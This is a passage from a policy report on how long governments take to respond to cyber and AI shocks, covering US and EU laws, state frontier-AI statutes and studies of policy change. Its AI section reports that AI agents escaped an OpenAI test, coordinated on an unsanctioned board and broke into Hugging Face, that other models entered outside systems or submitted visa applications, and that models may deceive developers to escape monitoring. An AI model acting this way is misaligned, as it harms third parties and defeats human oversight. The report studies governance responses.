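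The personnel-office breach had little influence on that act's content. The House had passed similar bills three times, most recently six weeks before the disclosure, and the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures had already given supporters a prominent example. A week after the disclosure, Senate leaders tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill but got only 56 of the 60 votes they needed. The act would not have prevented the theft, since the hackers had used a contractor's stolen login to enter a government system.

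The breach had more effect on other parts of the same spending law. One part drew on a bill that senators had introduced in July, after the disclosure. It required agencies to encrypt sensitive data and use multi-factor authentication, and it gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to issue emergency orders to other agencies. CISA used that power on the day the SolarWinds breach became public. Another part gave victims ten years of identity protection. As after September 11, reorganisation was slower. The administration announced a new bureau for background checks 232 days after the disclosure, and the work moved to the Pentagon only in 2019.

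The information-sharing act lapsed under its sunset clause at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods in temporary funding laws. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a ten-year renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, is blocking it. Paul wants the renewal to ban officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

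Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups, citing threats from AI, asked Congress in November to renew the act for ten years. So far, the uncertainty seems to have done limited harm. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, though newcomers may have held back. Because another short extension would do little harm, neither side is under much pressure to settle, much as with the surveillance power that lapsed in June 2026.

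Hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers, from Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The company discovered the intrusion on 29 July 2017 and disclosed it 40 days later. A credit freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's file, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name, but in many states the bureaus charged for it. Within about a week of the disclosure, senators proposed making freezes free. Congress included the proposal in the 2018 act that loosened Dodd-Frank, and the bureaus had to offer free freezes from September 2018.

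The breach very probably caused the free-freeze provision, but the provision passed when it did because it was part of a banking bill. Without a bill that banks wanted, it might have waited much longer. The freeze also cost the government nothing and the bureaus relatively little. Congress has not passed a general privacy law, which would limit what companies may collect and keep. In July 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The parties have disagreed for years about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Federal agencies and the states did penalize Equifax under existing authority. In July 2019, 683 days after the disclosure, the company agreed to pay them at least $575 million in a settlement.

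### Breach notification, state by state

Laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been stolen spread slowly, with no single decisive shock. In April 2002, hackers entered a California state computer that held payroll data on about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The state did not warn the employees until late May. Governor Gray Davis signed the first breach-notification law that September, about four months after the warning, and it took effect in July 2003.

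For more than two years, California was the only state that had passed a law requiring companies to notify people of data breaches. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal files on some 145,000 people to fraudsters. It first wrote only to Californians, because only California required a notice, and officials in other states demanded notices for their residents too. About 22 of the other 49 states passed laws that year. By the end of 2010, only four states had no law. Kentucky passed one in 2014 and New Mexico in 2017. South Dakota and Alabama were the last, in March 2018, six months after the Equifax disclosure and fifteen and a half years after California.

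No state passed a law in 2003 or 2004. About 45 per cent of the states that still lacked a law passed one in 2005, and about 8 per cent a year did so from 2011 to 2017. The ChoicePoint scandal led to new laws so quickly because other legislatures could copy the California statute, and because the notices exposed the unequal treatment.

Congress has never passed a general breach notification law, though members have proposed one since 2003 and the Solarium Commission recommended it. Federal notification rules cover only particular fields, such as health records since 2009. Companies want one national standard instead of fifty, but state attorneys general and consumer groups oppose any federal law that would replace stronger state ones. Each new state law probably also made a federal one less urgent. The 2022 reporting law requires reports to CISA but not notice to the people whose data was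 stolen.

### Salt Typhoon and a ruling that lasted ten months

In late September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American internet providers. Further reports showed that the hackers had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected companies.

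The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, responded on 16 January 2025, 113 days after the first report. It reinterpreted a 1994 law that requires carriers to make sure only lawful wiretaps take place on their premises. Under the new reading, carriers had a legal duty to secure their whole networks against unlawful access. The ruling took effect at once because it interpreted an existing law and did not require a new rule. The FCC also proposed that carriers certify a security plan each year.

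On 20 November 2025, 308 days later, a new FCC majority withdrew both the ruling and the proposal by two votes to one. It argued that the earlier commission had misread the 1994 law and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily. The dissenting commissioner replied that voluntary cooperation could not replace enforceable duties. The legal objection had some merit, because the 1994 law concerns wiretaps, not general network security. But the ruling, like President Ford's 1976 order on the intelligence agencies, was easy to undo once a new administration had changed the commission's majority. In January 2025 the new administration had also dismissed the members of the investigation board created after SolarWinds while they were studying Salt Typhoon.

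After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, Congress provided about $3 billion in December 2024 to help small carriers remove Chinese equipment from their networks. The money went to a programme that Congress had created in 2020 and underfunded from the start. The intrusions probably helped to close the funding gap, although the hackers had mostly exploited weaknesses in American-made equipment and old, unpatched flaws.

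### NIS2 in Europe

The European Union's main cybersecurity law, the second Network and Information Security directive (NIS2), was prompted more by a scheduled review than by a shock. The first directive, from 2016, required the European Commission to review it by May 2021. The Commission consulted the public in the summer of 2020 and proposed a replacement on 16 December 2020, three days after the SolarWinds disclosure. The proposal could not have been written in three days, so matching laws to the nearest preceding shock would give a misleading response time for NIS2.

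Governments and the European Parliament adopted NIS2 on 14 December 2022, almost exactly two years after the proposal. It covers far more organisations than its predecessor and requires them to give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The Colonial Pipeline attack and the war in Ukraine happened during the negotiations and may have sped them up, though two years is not unusually fast for an EU law of this size.

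An EU directive generally binds companies only after their country has written it into national law. The deadline for NIS2 was 17 October 2024. In November 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing it, and in May 2025 it sent a second warning to 19 of them. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, 415 days late. Belgium's law was ready on time, so Belgian companies have had to report incidents since October 2024, under a directive that the EU adopted nine months after the United States passed its reporting law.

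## AI releases and incidents, 2022 to 2026

Governments have responded to AI shocks mainly with powers they already held and with promises from companies. The main exception is the European Union, which was already writing an AI law when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In the United States, no AI shock has yet led to a general federal law on AI models. The closest is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones.

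The release of ChatGPT was a shock similar to the launch of Sputnik. It caused no immediate injuries, but it showed millions of people how far a technology had come. The release has an exact date, though attention grew over several months, as it did with COVID-19. GPT-4, a more capable model, came out in March 2023, the same month an open letter called for a pause in training the largest systems.

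| Government act | Date | Days from ChatGPT's release | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order against OpenAI | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Yes, under existing authority |
| Chinese draft rules | 11 April 2023 | 132 | No |
| Chinese interim measures published | 13 July 2023 | 225 | Yes, from 15 August |
| Pledges by seven US companies | 21 July 2023 | 233 | No |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 334 | In small part, under existing authority |
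| EU AI Act signed | 13 June 2024 | 561 | Yes, in stages |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Yes |
| European Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | Yes |

### Italy, China and the United States

In March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. He relied on the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. He objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. The order also mentioned a fault on 20 March that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details, so an analyst could reasonably put the delay at 10 days, counting from the fault, instead of 120, counting from ChatGPT's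 release. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned on 28 April.

Every other EU country had the same privacy law and a regulator to enforce it, but none of them stopped the service, so having the power to respond quickly did not make a quick response likely.

China's internet regulator published its draft rules 12 days after the Italian order. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the rules were aimed at domestic rivals such as Baidu's chatbot, which had appeared in March. The regulator could draw on the synthetic media rules it had issued on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. It loosened the draft in response to consultation. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final version required them to take effective measures to improve the data. The final version also exempted systems that companies do not offer to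 the public in China.

In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 gave most of its instructions to federal agencies. Its main direct demand on developers was that they report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. The Republican platform of summer 2024 had promised the repeal. President Ford's limits on the intelligence agencies and the FCC's ruling after Salt Typhoon could also be reversed without an act of Congress.

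Laws in three US states now use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which AI models they cover, the same figure as in the 2023 federal executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by the danger of their use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. That scheme was poorly suited to a model that could serve almost any purpose. EU governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT, and the negotiating position they adopted six days after its release already had provisions on general-purpose systems, though it left most of the details for later.

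In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation that November, and negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December, 373 days after ChatGPT's release. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

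The EU enacted its AI Act 561 days after ChatGPT's release and 1,149 days after the European Commission proposed it. ChatGPT probably made the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models much stronger, and the chapter probably became law years earlier because the bill was already under negotiation.

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley). Bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission could not enforce the model duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

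The high-risk rules were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them on 19 November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates the Council's final adoption to 29 June 2026 and publication to 24 July, nine days before the deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. The EU took 222 days to agree on the postponement, about a fifth of the time it took to agree on the Act.

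The postponement did not change the chapter on general-purpose AI models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's powers over model providers do not depend on the high-risk dates, and cites a finding that the AI Office has too few staff for the work. The amending law also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says the bans start on 2 December 2026.

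The new law appeared in the same month as news that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers. The timing was a coincidence, as with NIS2 and SolarWinds. The Commission had drafted the text the previous autumn, and the Council had voted in June.

### State laws that came before the incidents

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. In August 2024 its legislature approved a stricter bill that would have required developers to test for catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics to study the subject. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which drew on the group's recommendations, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).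 The enactment lag is 1,034 days counted from ChatGPT's release, but no single event prompted the law.

| State | Signed | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with the main duties a year later | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |

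All three laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She signed only after the sponsors agreed to amendments, and the New York Law Journal (2025) attributes her caution to lobbying by technology companies. The amended law goes further than California's in some ways, although the Journal described it as going no further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office in the state's financial regulator with broad power to write rules, which California did not give its own agency.

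Illinois modelled its law on those of the other two states, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and added a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that an independent auditor must check whether the developer complies with the law, and that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both chambers passed the bill almost unanimously in May 2026.

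The California and New York laws preceded both AI shocks of 2026, the Mythos announcement in April and the break-in disclosed in July. Illinois lawmakers voted on their bill a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, which may have helped it pass, but the governor signed it before the break-in. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the aim was to have safeguards ready "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

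States passed AI laws despite federal opposition. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judged too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

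The laws may not cover the kind of incident that followed. New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody and began inside a cybersecurity test might not qualify. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws based on disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, but that speed can also make a law's definitions outdated within months.

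### Mythos and the order of 2 June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Like Sputnik, Mythos caused alarm because of what it made possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives.

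For a few weeks the White House seemed ready to regulate. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the retreat. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, but technology companies and other officials objected. The White House then planned to sign a weaker order on 21 May, with company chiefs attending, but withdrew it at the last minute because the president and his advisers had doubts and executives opposed it.

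Trump signed the order on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement. Under the leaked draft, developers would have offered the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before other partners. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days, and both versions let companies decline. In the final order, Trump also told agencies to strengthen federal networks and asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of software flaws.

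CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since most of the large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. The 56-day delay is short even compared with executive action after other shocks, but the government was writing down an existing practice. Companies' objections caused some of the delay and most of the difference between the licensing idea and the signed text.

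### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The incident was an actual failure with an identifiable victim, unlike ChatGPT and Mythos.

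The break-in was public by 23 July, when Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The table counts delays from that day, so each could be up to three weeks too short.

| Government act | Date | Days from 23 July 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill on risky models | 23 July 2026 | 0 | Proposal |
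| Letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | 11 | Demand under existing law |
| Alabama subpoena | 20 August | 28 | Binding, existing authority |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | 68 | Voluntary |
| California subpoena | 30 September | 69 | Binding, existing authority |
| Super Intelligence Force announced | 4 October | 73 | Existing authority |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 116 | Lawsuit under existing law |
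| Dates set for the accord's commitments | 3 December | 133 | Voluntary |
| Companies' deadline to hire auditors | 31 December | 161 | Voluntary |

The states' actions were the only ones that OpenAI could not legally refuse. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that the attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve its records and saying that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. These are general statutes, like the 1986 computer crime law that prosecutors used against Robert Morris. Alabama issued its subpoena 17 days after the letter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and sued about ten weeks later. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it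 endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court may take years to decide whether that is true, and its decision will mark the end of this response.

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page accord of 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking others (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

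Trump also signed an executive order that day, but its only significant change was to terminology. It directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A count of executive orders after the break-in would include this one as a response with a delay of 68 days, even though it only changed a name.

Five days later Trump announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and, by the White House's account, did not discuss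 new laws or rules. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

### From pledges to dates

The September accord gave no dates, but the task force obtained some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

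Six developers have pledged to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, about a year before Illinois, which has the most similar law, begins to require audits in January 2028. The Illinois requirement starts 544 days after the governor signed the law. An Illinois auditor must test compliance with the statute and report on it to the state, whereas the developers' pledges cover only the hiring. The pledges have no legal force, and the White House has set no date for the auditors to finish.

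Voluntary promises can still become legally binding. A company that advertises an audit and never carries it out may be misleading its customers, which consumer law already forbids, and legislators can later copy a promise's wording into law. Biden's voluntary pledges of July 2023 came 101 days before his executive order. The current administration has shown less interest in moving from pledges to binding rules. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance defended working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

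### July or September?

The White House accord came at least 68 days after the break-in became public. In the meantime, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own models had entered outside systems during tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Dempsey mentions similar reports from other developers and one published estimate that put the total in the tens of thousands. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards.

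Counted from Anthropic's last disclosure, the accord took 20 days. Counted from Coxon's resignation, it took less than a month.

The early state actions were clearly responses to the July shock. The attorneys general sent their letter about Hugging Face before most of the later disclosures. By 30 September the focus had widened. Dempsey notes that Bonta's subpoena referred to "incidents" in the plural, and Bonta said he was also monitoring the wider industry.

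The evidence on what prompted the accord is mixed. Its promise about hacking matches the July break-in and Anthropic's disclosures, and Reuters' account in The Straits Times attributes the pressure on the administration to the OpenAI and Anthropic hacks. The accord does not address Coxon's main complaint, that companies were racing towards something they could not control. But the companies signed only what they could accept, so the text is weak evidence of what had frightened people. Coxon may have done more to bring the executives to Washington than the wording suggests.

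A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. Republicans faced midterm elections on 3 November, and local anger about data centres added to their difficulties. An election so soon would give a president reason to act in September, whichever event had alarmed voters. A widely noticed New York Times story, which reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks, could not have prompted the meeting because it appeared on the day of the signing.

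The pledge probably took its subject from the events of July and its urgency from those of September. The WorldCom scandal gave accounting reform a similar push in 2002, but by then a Senate committee had finished a bill. In September 2026 Congress had no AI bill that far along, and the second wave of alarm led to a pledge.

The companies also controlled much of the timing. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of announcements by the developers, who knew of the incidents before outsiders could react. In October, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

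Ortutay also reports that some critics of the industry regard many of the incidents as ordinary security lapses by the companies, while others fear that agents could break away and pursue their own ends. Courts and attorneys general can deal with careless companies under existing law. But if the models themselves are dangerous, governments would need powers that no American agency clearly has, such as the power to stop a release.

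### The bills pending in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious federal proposals under consideration on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the administration's order a year earlier.

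| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval needed before a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

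Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That seems inconsistent with the June order, which makes early access voluntary. Companies may now find it hard to refuse a government they also want as a customer and ally, in which case "voluntary" understates the pressure on them. But an informal practice like this can end as quickly as it began, and the public cannot enforce it.

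The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would make developers liable when their models harm others in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, the issue that Coxon's resignation had raised and the accord had left out.

By 4 December, about four and a half months after the break-in, Congress had not passed a statute in response. It took between about seven and twenty-two months to legislate after the spy cases of the 1990s, the Colonial Pipeline attack and Lehman's failure, so this is not yet evidence that it won't. The break-in and Mythos, at eight months, are both censored cases, meaning that their final response times are not yet known. Any bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in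 a Congress that Democrats control.

The SAFE AI draft also has a long implementation lag. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it on the first day of the new session, companies would face most of its requirements in July 2028, two years after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

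## Studies that count many events

Several studies start from a full list of disasters, crises or countries, rather than from famous laws, and check what governments did. Most record whether policy changed within a fixed period, not how long the change took. Studies of agency rules do measure time, but they count from the day an agency began work on a rule, which may be years after the shock.

### Natural disasters and mass shootings

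Records of natural disasters cover the whole world and go back decades, so disasters are a good test of whether shocks change policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries. They measured policy by the scores, from 1 to 5, that governments gave their own progress on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk under the Hyogo Framework, a voluntary international agreement of 2005. They then checked whether average scores rose more from 2007–11 to 2011–15 in countries that had suffered unusually many disasters, deaths or losses in the first period, by their own historical standards.

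Scores did not rise more in countries that had been through a worse run of disasters than usual. The link was very weak and slightly negative, and allowing for income, starting scores and the type of disaster did not change the result. About three-quarters of the governments reported some progress, but those with a worse run of disasters tended to report a little less.

Japan's score did not change, although its losses in the period, which included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its long-run average. Yet Japan had opened a new nuclear regulator within nineteen months of the Fukushima accident. A general score for disaster policy can evidently miss a large reform in one field, so the result doesn't rule out that governments passed specific laws after specific shocks. Officials also scored their own governments, with no outside check. Because each score averages several years,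 the study cannot show how long any change took.

Mass shootings are closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they are sudden, local and known to everyone at once. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014, and on 169 mass shootings. They counted only shootings unconnected with gangs or other crime that killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or partners of the killer. They measured how much the number of bills and laws in a state differed from its usual level in the year after a shooting, and compared this with the change in other states over the same period. The timing of a shooting is close to random, so a difference between the two is good evidence that the shooting caused it. As a check, they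 assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found no effect.

A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15 per cent, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun murders, though that estimate is imprecise. The number of gun laws of all kinds rose by 9 per cent, but that could easily be chance. During COVID-19, state legislatures also introduced far more bills than they passed.

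The effect of a shooting on new laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republicans, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect under Democrats. They also found no significant rise in laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, and that exception is based on only eleven state-years. A count of all gun laws passed within a year of a shooting would therefore include many that loosened restrictions. Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened restrictions after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018. It raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 within 23 days, while in session, and let more teachers carry guns the following year.

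The figures on direction are based on 37 per cent of the laws, because the people who classified them often disagreed or thought a law neutral. The design also misses national effects. If one shooting prompted as many new laws in every other state as in the state where it happened, the comparison would show no effect.

### Twenty democracies after September 11

The September 11 attacks gave many governments the same shock on the same day. *Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio 2011) records which of 30 possible measures were in force in 20 Western democracies up to 2008. The measures included storing records of communications, holding suspects longer without charge and making deportation easier. All 20 countries tightened their laws, but to very different degrees. Britain and the United States adopted the full range, while Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries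 were reluctant to go far.

Neumayer, Plümper and Epifanio (2014), in *The "Peer-Effect" in Counterterrorist Policies*, used the same data to explain the differences. They argued that terrorists look for the softest of several equally attractive targets, so a government should worry about falling behind countries that face a similar threat and can ignore the rest. To test this, they estimated how many international attacks on each country's citizens to expect between 2001 and 2008, and sorted the countries into three groups. The estimate was 338 for the United States, 62 for Britain and 1 for Finland.

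Laws in similarly threatened countries had a large effect on how many measures a country adopted. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of measures among these peers was associated with about seven more measures at home. The same increase in a country's own threat level was associated with only a third of a measure more, although the effect was larger at the very top of the scale. Countries outside the peer group had no detectable influence. European Union law may explain part of the resemblance, because it required many of these countries to adopt biometric passports and make phone companies keep records at about the same time.

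The data could show roughly how quickly each country acted, but the researchers used them to explain how many measures it had in a given year. Their result still matters for measuring delays, because if a government legislates in response to its neighbours' laws, the time since the last attack at home does little to explain the timing of its response. Shor (2017), in *Why do They Legislate?*, studied 145 countries from 1970 to 2011 and notes that trends in counter-terrorism laws and attacks have diverged. Germany's nuclear phase-out after an accident in Japan is a similar case from another field.

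### Economic crises

Economists have studied whether crises lead to financial reform, by which they usually mean freeing banks and markets from state control. Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies each year from 1973 to 1996. They gave each economy 0 to 3 points on each of six aspects of policy, such as whether the government set interest rates, so the total ran from 0 for full control to 18 for full freedom. They counted a rise of three or more points in a year as a large reform.

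Nothing changed in over 76 per cent of the yearly observations. Small reforms made up 15 per cent, large reforms 5 per cent, and reversals the rest. Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts this pattern.

Different crises pushed policy in different directions. In a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, the yearly chance of a large reform was 9.7 per cent, against 3.1 per cent otherwise. Even in these crises, the most favourable to large reform, about nine years in ten passed without one. In a banking crisis, the chance of a large reform fell from 5.5 to 2.6 per cent, and the chance of a reversal rose from 2.3 to 9.5 per cent. Abiad and Mody suggest that governments avoided measures that might weaken banks further, and some nationalised them. These yearly chances are the closest this research comes to a hazard rate.

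*What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms?* uses a larger sample, covering 60 countries from 1980 to 2005, and reaches a different conclusion. It reports that banking crises hasten financial reform and that external debt crises are the main trigger. The disagreement may come from differences in the countries and years covered, and perhaps in what counts as reform. Neither result applies easily to the laws that followed the failures of Enron and Lehman Brothers, because those laws added controls, which would register on Abiad and Mody's scale as a reversal, if at all.

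A crisis can also slow down policy in unrelated fields. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, measured the size of changes in social, environmental and "morality" policy (on matters such as abortion and euthanasia) in 13 European countries between 1980 and 2013. They expected economic crises to take up national leaders' limited attention and to hold back morality policy most, because it has little to do with the economy.

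Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found that in a crisis, changes in policy areas remote from the economy became smaller and big shifts became rarer, but the shifts that did happen were especially extreme. Earlier researchers had usually measured such patterns with a single statistic, kurtosis, which reflects how many extreme values a set of data contains. Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues argue that kurtosis cannot show whether ordinary changes became smaller, so they measured the ordinary spread and the extremes separately. Their findings suggest that a recession or war could delay the response to an unrelated shock, as September 11 may have delayed changes to counterintelligence law after the Hanssen case. But the study measured the size of changes, so it does not show how many months such a delay would last.

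### How long agencies take to write rules

After a law passes, agencies often still have to write detailed rules, as they did after the 2010 banking reform. The most useful figures on this stage come from GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which examined all 58 significant standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. The standards took between 15 months and 19 years to complete, with an average of seven years and nine months.

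| Decade of completion | Standards | Average months before the proposal | Average months from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 1990s | 23 | 68 | 50 | 118 |
| 2000s | 10 | 55 | 36 | 91 |
| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 54 | 39 | 93 |

More than half of the time passed before OSHA published a proposal. GAO measured from the agency's first announcement that it was working on a standard, so these figures leave out the time between an accident and the decision to act. Officials and outside experts blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts.

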